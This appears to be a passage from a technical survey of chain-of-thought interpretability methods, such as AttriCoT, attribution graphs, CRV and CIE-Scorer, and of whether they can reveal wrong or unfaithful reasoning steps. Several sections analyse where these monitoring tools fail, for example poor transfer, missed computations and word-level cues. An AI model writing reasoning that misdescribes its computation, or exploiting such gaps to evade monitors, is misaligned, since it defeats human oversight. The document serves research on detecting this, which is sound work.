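Token scores of 3, 2, 1 and 1 give a strength of 3.5 and a consistency of 1. Scores of 3, −2, 1 and −1 give the same strength but a consistency of 0.14. Wang and colleagues look for segments with high strength and moderate consistency, because they found that very consistent segments often just restate or explain an answer the model already has.

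They chose gradients partly because gradients also capture indirect influence. Gradients do capture influence through the cache, but the calculation keeps the words of the trace fixed. An early step therefore gets no credit for causing the model to write 120 instead of 90 later on.

In traces from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 30% to 40% of the segments accounted for 80% of the total strength, whether or not the answer was right. The model's predictions were more certain in the important segments than in the rest. About 40% of the important segments came after the model had first reached the right answer.

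Wang and colleagues tested the scores mainly by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on full traces while letting it learn only from the important segments. With one answer per problem, its accuracy was 46.9%, compared with 44.8% after learning from every segment and 45.1% after learning from randomly chosen ones. With many sampled answers per problem, the three results were 51.7%, 50.9% and 50.8%. Cutting the traces into 33.5 segments on average instead of 22.5 raised the single-answer accuracy to 51.5% but barely changed the sampled accuracy, so the single-answer results are probably noisy. Even a clear gain would show only that the important segments are good training material, which they could be without having caused the original answer.

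### Scoring steps directly

The other approach is to choose the steps first and never compute token-to-token scores. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, do this with AttriCoT. They divide the prompt into $S$ units and the model's output into $T$ units, splitting the output at blank lines and merging steps if there are more than 100. They then remove one unit at a time and run the model once over the remaining text, without generating new text, to measure how probable each later unit still is. Ten prompt units and 100 output units take 110 runs, plus one for the original text, and yield 5,950 pairwise scores. By comparison, resampling Bogdan and colleagues' average trace 100 times at every sentence takes over 14,000 rollouts.

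AttriCoT interprets these measurements with a structural causal model, here a set of linear equations. For output unit $y_t$, the equation is

$$\log P(y_t) = \gamma_t + \sum_{s=1}^{S} \alpha_{s,t}\,[x_s] + \sum_{\tau=1}^{t-1} \beta_{\tau,t}\,[y_\tau] + u_t$$

$\log P$ is the average over the unit's tokens, each bracket is 1 if its unit is present and 0 if it is absent, and $u_t$ covers whatever the other terms leave out. AttriCoT fits the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by linear regression and uses them as the scores.

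The default setting removes each unit once, by itself, so the regression fits perfectly and each coefficient is just the measured drop in log probability when that unit is missing. If a step has an average log probability of −0.4 with the full text and −1.1 without step 7, then step 7 scores 0.7. A version that needs more computation also removes random pairs of units, so the coefficients no longer just equal the measured drops, but it improved the results on school arithmetic by less than 1%.

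Wei and colleagues tested the method on traces from four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The five datasets covered school arithmetic, harder mathematics, graduate-level science, questions from 14 fields, and logic puzzles. For each output unit, they removed up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with the highest scores, and measured how far its log probability fell. The area under this curve is high if the ranking is good. Some results for school arithmetic:

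| Model that wrote the trace | AttriCoT | Bogdan and colleagues' masking method | GPT-OSS-120B reading the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 231 | 196 | 136 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 217 | 182 | 143 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 139 | 123 | 62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 167 | 161 | 72 |

AttriCoT also came first on the other datasets, except for a narrow loss on logic puzzles with Qwen3-8B. However, the test favors AttriCoT, which ranks units by the drop in log probability after removing one, because the test measures the same kind of drop after removing several. The masking method instead measures changes in the whole distribution over possible tokens. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that ranked the earlier units only by reading the text, scored low. Its scores suggest that a reader would often misjudge which earlier steps a given step depends on, although the test's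 bias toward AttriCoT makes the gap between the two look larger than it is.

Wei and colleagues note that their method removes only one unit at a time and uses only linear equations. Both limitations matter when a trace derives the same result twice. Removing either derivation leaves the other for the model to use, so single removals miss both, and a linear equation cannot express that the model needs at least one of them.

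### Why a good score doesn't locate the computation

Attribution papers call their deletion tests "faithfulness" tests. These tests measure whether a ranking of pieces of text predicts how removing those pieces changes the output. This is narrower than testing whether an explanation states what caused the output. Removing text can also leave a passage unlike anything the model would normally read.

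A ranking can pass such a test without revealing anything about the computation between the text and the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit. A model that carried the one would also need both numbers. Deleting either number would ruin the answer in both models, so both could get the same attribution scores. The scores would show that the answer depends on 36 and 59, but not how the model added them.

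Using the model's internals to compute a score doesn't solve this. FlashTrace calculates contributions for every layer and head, but sums them into one number per token. Keeping the layers separate would show where a lot of information moved, but not what it was. Wei and colleagues also tried a version of their method that needs less compute. It blocks attention to a unit in a single layer and skips most of the layers above. On school arithmetic, it reached less than half of AttriCoT's score with three of the four models and just over half with the fourth. The layer that worked best was halfway up one model and about three-quarters of the way up the others. Because this version skips so much of the network, these results can't show which layers normally carry a step's influence.

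Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction for tracing influence, not a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation, and Wei and colleagues state that they do not study internal mechanisms. Pan and colleagues propose first using a fast attribution method to find the passages that matter in a long text, then tracing the model's features and circuits only in those passages.

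## Tracing the circuit behind a single step

The main tool for tracing how a model got from 36 and 59 to 95 is the attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to the next in a particular computation. Researchers have begun to build these graphs for individual steps in a chain of thought and to test whether the graphs can be used to detect steps that are wrong or that misdescribe the computation.

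### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can list the features in an activation, but it's less useful for finding out how one feature led to another. Between them lies an MLP, and because MLPs are nonlinear, the effect of any one feature depends on all the others. A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates the MLP. Instead of rebuilding its own input, as an SAE does, it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input $x$:

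$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad W_{\text{dec}}\,a \approx \mathrm{MLP}(x)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training keeps most entries of $a$ at zero. Each active feature adds its own fixed direction to the output, so researchers can replace the MLP with the transcoder and see what each feature contributes.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train cross-layer transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer model. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, so a property that many layers pass along can appear in the graph as a single feature.

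Replacing all the MLPs gives a replacement model that doesn't always behave like the original. The best version for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. These cases were harder than average because the researchers left out tokens that the original had predicted with more than 80% confidence, but the two models still disagree too often for the replacement to simply stand in for the original.

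### Building and pruning the graph

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version, the local replacement model, for each prompt. At every layer and position they add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP's output. They also freeze the attention weights, and the numbers used for rescaling, at the values they had in the original run. The features' contributions to one another then simply add up. If source feature $s$ has strength $a_s$ and is connected to target $t$ with weight $w_{s \to t}$, the edge between them and the target's total input are

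$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

For example, a feature with strength 3 and weight 0.4 contributes 1.2. If a second feature contributes 0.5 and a third −0.2, the target's input is 1.5, most of it from the first feature.

The graph contains the prompt's tokens, the active features, the most likely next tokens, and an error node for each correction. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show where their contributions come from. The corrections make the local replacement model's output identical to the original model's however bad the transcoders are, so matching outputs are not evidence that the graph shows the original model's mechanism. To check the mechanism, the researchers change a feature's strength in the original model and see whether other features respond as the graph predicts. They report that the responses usually agree with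 the graph qualitatively, with some deviations.

Their main example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The attribution graph has one path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote the word's first letter, to a feature for saying "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects which positions the attention heads attend to, which the graph can't show because the attention weights are frozen. Attribution graphs can therefore show what information moved between positions, but not why the model moved it.

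Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Researchers prune the graph by keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, including indirect influence through other nodes. With the default settings, this removes about nine in ten nodes, and the pruned graph explains 20% less of the behavior. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. Memory can also limit the size of the graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces only the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs don't fit in memory.

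### Spotting wrong steps from their graphs

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether the graph of a wrong step looks different from that of a correct one. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), has four stages, which they applied to Llama 3.1 8B:

1. They train a transcoder for each of the model's 32 MLPs. Each has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at a time.
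2. They build one attribution graph per step with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library, keeping at most 4,096 features.
3. They prune the graph to the parts that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then summarize it in a fixed list of numbers. These include the number of active features in each layer, the strength and influence of the features, the influence of the error nodes, the density of the connections, and the model's uncertainty about the next token.
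4. They train a classifier, an ensemble of decision trees, to predict from these numbers whether the step is wrong.

The steps came from Boolean expressions such as "(True and False) or True", arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. For the first two, the researchers kept only steps that a program and a larger language model both labeled correct or both labeled incorrect. For GSM8K, they used the language model's labels and checked some by hand. They dropped every step after the first mistake in a trace, because it's unclear whether a correct calculation that uses a wrong number from an earlier step should count as correct.

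The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Task | Wrong steps | Best baseline, AUROC | CRV, AUROC | Correct steps flagged when CRV catches 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 76.45 | 92.47 | 37.09% |
| Boolean | 0.2% | 58.81 | 75.87 | 79.17% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 62.55 | 70.17 | 79.61% |

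Most of CRV's alarms on arithmetic would be false despite its impressive score of 92.47, because errors are so rare. Of 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 are wrong and 9,880 are correct. To catch 114 of the wrong steps, CRV would also flag 37.09% of the correct ones, or about 3,660, so only 3% of the steps it flagged would be wrong. For Boolean steps, the figure would be about 0.24%, barely above the 0.2% expected from flagging steps at random. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more errors. Averaged over all thresholds, the share of flagged steps that were wrong was 29% for arithmetic, 14% for GSM8K, and 1% for Boolean steps.

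The comparison with the baselines is also less favorable to graphs than it looks. On each task, the best baseline was a simple formula that used the model's output scores and needed no training on labeled errors. The researchers also trained probes on the same labels, but these scored only 53 to 56. On two of the three tasks, the simplest probe worked best on layer 0, which holds the token embeddings before the model has computed anything. These probes evidently detected almost nothing in the model's computation, perhaps because they used one layer and averaged over the whole step. Nikankin and colleagues' probes, which predicted a different property, combined all layers and did much better. A stronger probe might close some of the gap.

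It's also unclear how much the shape of the graph matters. On arithmetic, leaving out the measures of shape, such as density and path length, lowered AUROC only from 92.47 to 90.89, while leaving out the strength and influence of the features lowered it to 88.31. A list of active features, without the connections between them, might therefore do nearly as well as the full graph.

CRV transfers poorly to new tasks. When trained on arithmetic steps and tested on GSM8K, it scored 57.04, below the untrained baseline. In the two transfers between Boolean expressions and GSM8K, it scored 44 and 46, worse than guessing. One classifier trained on all three tasks did almost as well as the specialized ones on arithmetic and GSM8K, so the training examples seem to be the limiting factor. This seriously limits its use for oversight, because someone who wants to catch a new kind of error would first need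 many labeled examples of it.

### Which token the graph explains

An attribution graph explains the model's prediction at one position, but a step spans many positions. CRV uses the last token of the step. In "Multiply 7 by the result: 7 * 14 = 98", the last token is 98, and the model's prediction there is for what follows the step, probably a line break. It predicted 98 one token earlier and "Multiply" before that. The computations behind those earlier predictions enter the graph only if they also affect the prediction of what follows the step.

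So the graph is closer to showing the model just after it has made a mistake than while it is making one. Zhao and colleagues defend this choice by suggesting that the signs of a flawed computation are clearest once the step is complete. They also tried the last token of the previous step, where the model selects the first token of the new one. With this earlier position, AUROC fell from 92.47 to 85.95 on arithmetic and from 75.87 to 68.66 on Boolean steps. On GSM8K, the two positions did about equally well, with 70.32 for the earlier and 70.17 for the later. The researchers describe the later position as clearly and consistently better, but it scored higher in only five of their nine comparisons.

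The result for the earlier position means that some errors are partly predictable before the model has written any of the step. This could be because the model has already formed a wrong plan, or because some expressions are harder than others. CRV still outperformed the baselines among arithmetic expressions with the same number of operators, so difficulty measured by operator count doesn't explain its advantage.

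Neither position shows the whole step. In the multiplication example, the model had to decide to multiply, pick 14 as the number to multiply, and work out 98. It made these three decisions at different positions, so each would need its own graph. The model was wrong to multiply, but it calculated 7 × 14 correctly.

### Correcting a mistake with one feature

That example comes from a case where the researchers used a graph to repair the model's reasoning. The model had to evaluate (7*((5+9)+7)). It correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied by 7 to get 98 and added 7 to get 105. It should have added 7 first to get 21, then multiplied by 7 to get 147.

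CRV flagged the multiplication, and the measures that contributed most to the flag indicated an unusually strong feature in a late layer. The researchers traced this to a last-layer feature associated with multiplication. They reran the model up to the mistake and held this feature at zero. The model then wrote "Add 7 to the result: 14 + 7 = 21" and reached the right answer, 147.

This shows that the feature contributed to the mistake, but gives little evidence of where the mistake originated. A feature in the last layer has no later layers to act on, so it can affect the current prediction only by making particular tokens more or less likely. Suppressing this feature probably made the model less likely to write "Multiply", which left "Add" as the obvious alternative. Forbidding the word could have had much the same effect. The reason the model favored multiplying too early must lie in earlier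 layers or in which tokens its attention heads attended to.

In a second case, the model had to evaluate (-(5+(4*9))) and wrote −1 − 41 = −42 in its last step. Strengthening a multiplication feature made it write −1 × 41 = −41 instead. Zhao and colleagues present the two repairs as a proof of concept and do not give a success rate over many errors.

The repair also depended on a person who knew what the feature meant. CRV's classifier uses only counts and averages, so it can't distinguish a feature for multiplication from one for French. It also doesn't check whether the written step describes the computation. "Multiply 7 by the result: 7 * 14 = 98" may faithfully describe what the model did, even though the step is wrong. A model could equally write a correct step that describes a method it didn't use, and CRV couldn't detect this.

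### Comparing circuits with sentences

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents CIE-Scorer, a method meant to detect this second kind of problem. It builds one circuit per sentence and measures how far the sequence of circuits is from the sequence of sentences. Shen, Tan and colleagues also used Llama 3.1 8B, with the transcoders from CRV.

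To save computation, CIE-Scorer first picks a few tokens in each sentence. It discards tokens the model was nearly certain of. It then replaces each remaining token with an alternative, has the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measures how much the meaning and the model's later predictions change. The graph's nodes can sit only at the tokens that produce the largest changes, and the software traces the graph back from the last of these tokens. A small neural network compresses the graph into one vector, $x^{\text{int}}$.

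The written side of the comparison isn't actually text. For each sentence, CIE-Scorer averages the model's activations in layer 15 and converts the average into a vector $x^{\text{ext}}$ of the same length. It then builds one graph from the circuit vectors and another from the sentence vectors, with an edge from each sentence to the next and further edges between similar ones. The score is the Fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance between the two graphs:

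$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \left[\alpha\left(A^{\text{ext}}_{ij} - A^{\text{int}}_{kl}\right)^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\|x^{\text{ext}}_i - x^{\text{int}}_k\|^2\right]\pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}$$

Here $\pi_{ik}$ is the extent to which sentence $i$ is paired with circuit $k$, and the formula uses the pairing that gives the smallest total. The first term compares the edges $A$, the second compares the vectors, and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. A trace with a high score counts as unfaithful.

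The researchers tested CIE-Scorer on four sets of questions, about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine, for which people had labeled each trace as faithful or unfaithful. Its accuracy was 69% on logic and 77% or 78% on the other three. It beat the best competing method on each set by 3 to 12 percentage points. CRV reached 68% on misconceptions and 63% on algebra, and ran out of memory on the other two sets. The comparison with untrained methods is only approximate, because the researchers probably scored them on different traces from CIE-Scorer. On misconceptions, the untrained methods' accuracies are all multiples of 1/90, but CIE-Scorer's 78.0% is impossible with 90 traces.

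A bigger problem is that a high score doesn't establish that the words and the computation disagree. Both vectors come from the model's activations, and the networks that produce them learn from the human labels to make the distance between them small for faithful traces and large for unfaithful ones. A high score therefore means only that a trace resembles those that people called unfaithful. The labels don't establish a disagreement either, because the annotators judged the traces by visible signs, such as reasoning that seems to justify an answer chosen in advance, and had no independent record of what the model had computed.

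The method as described also builds each circuit from only the question and the sentence being traced, without the sentences in between. The activations would differ from those in the original run, especially late in a trace, where a sentence depends heavily on what came before. CIE-Scorer could still be useful as a detector, and removing the network that compresses the circuits lowered its accuracy on all four sets. But it doesn't show an overseer which part of a sentence is untrue or what the model did instead.

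### Copying attention heads between runs

Attribution graphs freeze the attention weights, so researchers need other methods to study which heads matter. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) copied the outputs of individual heads from a run with a chain of thought into a run without one. Mehrafarin and colleagues had similarly copied whole activations.

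They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 32 arithmetic word problems. For every token of the written reasoning, they copied the output of one head at a time into the direct-answer run, at the position right after "The answer is". They then measured how close the predicted next token came to the prediction in the run with reasoning. No single head made a meaningful difference, so they grouped the tokens by part of speech, chose the three most effective heads for each group, and copied all the chosen heads' outputs at once.

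This reduced the average difference between the two predictions from 0.387 to 0.242, on a scale where 0 means identical and 0.693 is the maximum. A second measure uses the margin $M$, the score of the right answer's first token minus that of its strongest competitor:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{direct}}}{M_{\text{reasoning}} - M_{\text{direct}}}$$

If the margin is −2 without reasoning and 4 with it, raising it to −1 recovers 1/6 of the difference. The average recovery was 0.178, and it was still 0.096 when the copied outputs came from a different problem. Those outputs don't contain the original problem's numbers, so more than half of the effect may come from something general, such as a signal that a calculated number should come next.

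Dura and colleagues also switched off the chosen heads while the model reasoned in writing. Accuracy fell from 65.6% to zero, compared with 37.5% when they switched off the same number of random heads. But switching off heads chosen for their response to random activations lowered accuracy to 12.5%, only four problems above zero. Many of the chosen heads also matter for plain sums such as "14 + 312 =", so they aren't specific to written reasoning.

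Grouping by part of speech makes the results hard to connect to steps. A number in the first sentence goes in the same group as a number in the last, even if one is copied from the question and the other is calculated. The experiment supports the view that many heads together carry what the model gains from reasoning, but it doesn't show which sentence each head depends on.

### What a long trace would cost

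Testing all the heads took about 30 seconds per token of reasoning, even for this very small model. At that rate, an average trace from the study by Bogdan and colleagues would take about 35 hours to test.

Attribution graphs have a similar problem. That trace would need 144 graphs at one per sentence, or over 4,000 at one per token, and each graph has to cover more text than the last. CRV's transcoders can have 128 × 32 = 4,096 active features at every token, and CRV allows at most 4,096 features in a whole graph. After 150 tokens, a graph can therefore include at most one in 150 of the features that may have been active, and after 4,000 tokens, one in 4,000. The software keeps the most influential features, but it could leave out a computation spread over many weak ones.

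Zhao and colleagues describe CRV as a scientific instrument that requires far too much computation for routine monitoring. They also avoided reasoning models, because searching and backtracking would make single steps harder to study. CIE-Scorer uses about half of CRV's peak memory and traces 62% to 69% fewer tokens, but it does this by leaving out most of each sentence.

People also have to interpret the graphs, usually by grouping similar features and naming the groups by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates some of this work. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) limits the graphs to features for what changed when a base model became a reasoning model. This helps researchers study what the extra training added, but a reasoning model may still do arithmetic much as the base model did, and the graphs would then omit the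 calculation that determined the answer.

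## Sparse autoencoder features tied to reasoning steps

Attribution graphs take too much computation to build for every sentence of a long trace. Running a sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes far less, because its encoder does little more than multiply each activation by a matrix. If a single SAE feature fired exactly when a model backtracked, an overseer could follow the backtracking through thousands of tokens without building any graphs. Several teams have reported features that seem to track reasoning, but researchers disagree about whether these features respond to the reasoning or to the words that usually accompany it.

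### Finding features by contrast

Most searches for reasoning features start from two collections of text, one with written reasoning and one without. Researchers run a model over both, record how strongly each SAE feature activates, and keep the features that differ most. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, use a typical version of this method. They cut the texts into pieces of 64 tokens, take each feature's highest activation in each piece, and compute Cohen's $d$:

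$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{\,\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{other}}}{s_i}$$

Here $\bar{a}_i$ is the average activation of feature $i$ in each collection, and $s_i$ is the standard deviation within the collections. A feature that averages 5 on reasoning and 3 on other text, with a standard deviation of 2, has a $d$ of 1. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

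The 100 highest-ranked features had an average $d$ of 0.68 to 1.04, depending on the model, the layer and the reasoning texts. Even so, their activations on the two collections overlap a lot. When the researchers instead ranked features by how well each one separated the collections, a top feature activated more strongly on a random piece of reasoning than on a random piece of other text only 67% of the time.

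Differences in SAE features between texts can also have little to do with reasoning. In *Towards Interpretable and Inference-Optimal CoT Reasoning with Sparse Autoencoder-Guided Generation*, Zhao, Shankarampeta and colleagues (2025) grouped tokens into clusters by their SAE features and counted how often one cluster followed another in solutions to mathematics problems. They then scored new text by how common its transitions between clusters were. With one small model, school arithmetic scored 74 per token and Wikipedia scored 5. They propose using such scores to guide a model toward good reasoning, but digits and equals signs alone could produce a gap like this.

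Researchers often support the claim that a feature represents reasoning by steering the model, adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. According to Ma and colleagues, earlier studies found that models reasoned at greater length and with more confidence when steered with features chosen for being more active on reasoning traces than on other text. A feature for the word "wait" could have the same effect. It would meet the selection criterion because the word is common in traces and rare elsewhere. Strengthening it would make the model write "wait" more often and then tend to reconsider, as text usually does after that word.

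Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, with each of its three top-ranked features at twice the feature's highest natural strength. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The lowest figure is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, although their abstract describes the changes as minimal. Steering this strong may simply have disrupted the model, so the result is weak evidence of what the features represent.

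The effects of suppressing features are also hard to interpret. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports that suppressing the three most active reasoning features in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model severely damaged its formal mathematical output, whatever role each feature seemed to have. The paper concludes that the same features encode both the reasoning and its formatting. But removing any three features this active might do similar damage.

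### Inserting a few words

Ma and colleagues therefore treat contrast as only the first of three requirements. A genuine reasoning feature must activate reliably on reasoning and much less on other text. It must stay inactive on text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider". It must also stay active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing the logic.

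The tests of these requirements covered 22 configurations, which differed in model, layer, reasoning texts or method of ranking features. The six models had between 2 and 12 billion parameters. Half of the reasoning texts were traces for hard mathematics problems, and half were for general questions. The non-reasoning text came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly ordinary writing.

To test the second requirement, they found the tokens and short phrases that activated each candidate feature most strongly, then inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They usually added three tokens to a 64-token passage. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting the tokens at the start, scattering them or replacing random words. For each method, they compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones, and they classified the feature by the largest shift.

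In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded to the inserted tokens. In the other eight, the range was 43% to 96%. The main configurations had 100 candidates each, and adding them up gives a more detailed picture:

| Shift caused by the inserted tokens | Cohen's $d$ | Share of 1,400 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
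| small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| negligible | below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

The range of 45% to 90% includes small shifts, which can be as little as a fifth of a standard deviation. Saying that a few words activate a feature with so small a shift would be an exaggeration. The large and medium shifts, which together cover 56% of the candidates, are much better evidence that a feature responds to particular words.

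Averages can also overstate the effect. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, inserting three tokens into ordinary text raised the candidates' median activation from 26 to 69, about a third of the way to the median of 144 on reasoning. The mean rose from 417 to 550, nearly reaching the mean of 558 on reasoning.

The researchers selected candidates by each feature's highest activation in a piece, which may have favored features that fire strongly once, at a word like "Wait", over features that are weakly active throughout a long deduction. The candidates may therefore be more likely than other features in the dictionary to respond to particular words.

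### Counterexamples written by a language model

About a quarter of the candidate features hardly responded to inserted tokens. For these, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro search for counterexamples. Gemini received a feature's top tokens and the passages that activated it most, and hypothesized what the feature detects. It then wrote five texts without reasoning that fit the hypothesis, and five paraphrases of the reasoning passages. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature at more than half of the feature's highest activation on reasoning passages. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that value. The search ended after three counterexamples of each kind or ten rounds.

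One feature in Gemma 3 4B fired on traces that split a problem into parts and handle each in turn. It also fired on instructions for packing china that began with wrapping the plates separately. It didn't fire on a paraphrase that calculated a duration in plain statements. Gemini's explanation was that the feature detects words such as "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step writing.

The researchers tested 248 features this way in the main configurations and 126 in the others. Gemini classified none of them as a genuine reasoning feature.

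This result is less damning than it sounds, partly because some of the counterexamples are questionable. A person who wants the china to arrive safely and decides to wrap the plates separately is planning, so a feature for planning should fire. Some paraphrases also leave out part of the reasoning. In one original passage, the writer looks at the numbers in a problem about stickers and works out that it calls for subtraction. The paraphrase keeps the calculation but replaces that decision with a statement that the problem requires basic arithmetic.

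The test was also very strict, because Gemini could make up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample and needed only three successes. Many widely accepted SAE features would probably fail it too, including the feature for "starts with S" that misses the word "short". Ma and colleagues did not run the procedure on features with an accepted meaning, so there is no baseline. Their result shows that these features don't match reasoning exactly. An overseer would also want to know how often a feature is wrong on text that models normally write, which a search for worst cases can't measure.

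### Why a sparse code might keep the cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect SAEs to pick up cue words. They treat an activation during reasoning as the sum of a constant part and a varied part:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ stands for a cue, such as the word "wait", that recurs in every trace. The random vector $g$ stands for everything that differs between one piece of reasoning and another. Its average squared length is 1, spread evenly over $n$ other directions. The dictionary $W$ is perfect, with one feature for each direction, so any loss must come from the penalty on active features. The code is the vector $z$ that minimizes

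$$\|h - Wz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

All the directions are at right angles, so the solution is simple. The penalty moves every entry toward zero by $\lambda/2$, and any entry smaller than that becomes zero. The cue loses little, since its whole strength $a$ sits in one entry. The varied part has only about $b/\sqrt{n}$ in each of its entries, and as $n$ grows, more of them fall below the threshold. The theorem limits the share of the varied part's squared length that the code can be expected to recover:

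$$\text{share recovered} \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

Here $u$ is the threshold divided by the typical size of an entry. Suppose $\lambda/b = 0.2$, which puts the threshold at $0.1b$. With 100 directions, a typical entry is also $0.1b$, so $u = 1$ and the code recovers at most 48% of the varied part. With 900 directions, a typical entry is $0.033b$, so $u = 3$ and the code recovers at most 0.3%. The exact formula in the proof gives 15% and 0.04%. A cue as strong as the varied part ($a = b$) keeps 90% of its strength in both cases.

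Many SAEs keep a fixed number $K$ of the strongest features instead of penalizing their total strength. For these, the paper proves that the share is at most $\frac{K}{n}(2\ln(2n) + 2)$. With $K = 10$ features and $n = 900$ directions, this bound is 19%.

The theorem assumes a ready-made dictionary and does not account for how an SAE learns its features. It also treats the varied part as pure noise, which no dictionary could compress, whereas real pieces of reasoning presumably share patterns. Its most important limit is the assumption that the cue is the only constant direction. If a network represented "I am now backtracking" as a direction, that direction would be as constant as the one for "wait", and the same mathematics would preserve it. The theorem shows that a sparse code favors whatever stays constant across traces, which need not be a word. Ma and colleagues present the theorem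 as motivation for their experiments. They also accept that information about reasoning may be spread over many features, none of which would pass their tests alone.

### One sparse code for a whole step

Another way to get away from single words is to analyze whole steps. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, argue that token-level features mix what is new in a step with what the text already contained. Their step-level sparse autoencoder (SSAE) gives each step a single sparse vector meant to hold only the new information.

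An ordinary SAE rebuilds an activation, but the SSAE rebuilds the text of a step. Its encoder is a small language model that reads the context $C_k$ (the question and the earlier steps), a separator, and the finished step $s_k$. The encoder's activation at the last token, $h_k$, then passes through one more layer to give the sparse code:

$$\hat{h}_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_k + b)$$

The decoder, also a small language model, reads the same context followed by the code and tries to write the step token by token. If the step consists of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$, training minimizes

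$$-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P(t_i \mid C_k, \hat{h}_k, t_{<i}) + \lambda\,\|\hat{h}_k\|_1$$

The second term is the same sparsity penalty as in an ordinary SAE. Because the decoder can read the context, the code doesn't have to repeat it. In the train example, the code for "That leaves 1.5 hours" only has to convey that the step subtracts the stop, since the decoder can get the numbers from the context.

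Yang and colleagues describe this limit on the code as an information bottleneck. They set a target of 10 for the total strength. Training raises $\lambda$ by 1% when the average is above the target and lowers it by 1% when it is below. They also add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every entry in the code, so that tiny differences can't carry information.

The bottleneck leaves plenty of room to store a step's exact wording, though the penalty discourages it. With this much noise, two values have to differ by about 0.04 for the decoder to distinguish them reliably, so a total of 10 amounts to 250 distinguishable units. The smaller version of the SSAE can spread these units over its 896 entries in roughly $2^{860}$ ways, which gives it a capacity of about 860 bits, enough to encode 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. On average, about 260 of its entries (29%) are active,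 compared with at most 128 of 131,072 in the transcoders used in Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV).

### What the codes predict

Yang and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict properties of a step from its code, and compared the results with those from token-level SAE features that a transformer had pooled over the step. They used school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and harder competition problems from MATH-500. The simple guess in the table is the most common label, the average length, or the overall frequency of first tokens.

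| Property of the step | Simple guess | Pooled token features | SSAE, Qwen version | SSAE, Llama version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, GSM8K | 70.5% | 74.4% | 78.6% | 80.6% |
| Correct, MATH-500 | 70.7% | 86.9% | 82.7% | 86.2% |
| Fits the earlier steps, MATH-500 | 55.1% | 67.4% | 76.6% | 71.9% |
| Error in length, GSM8K (tokens) | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Error in length, MATH-500 (tokens) | 33.3 | 30.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
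| First-token perplexity, GSM8K | 61.0 | 61.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| First-token perplexity, MATH-500 | 75.0 | 18.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

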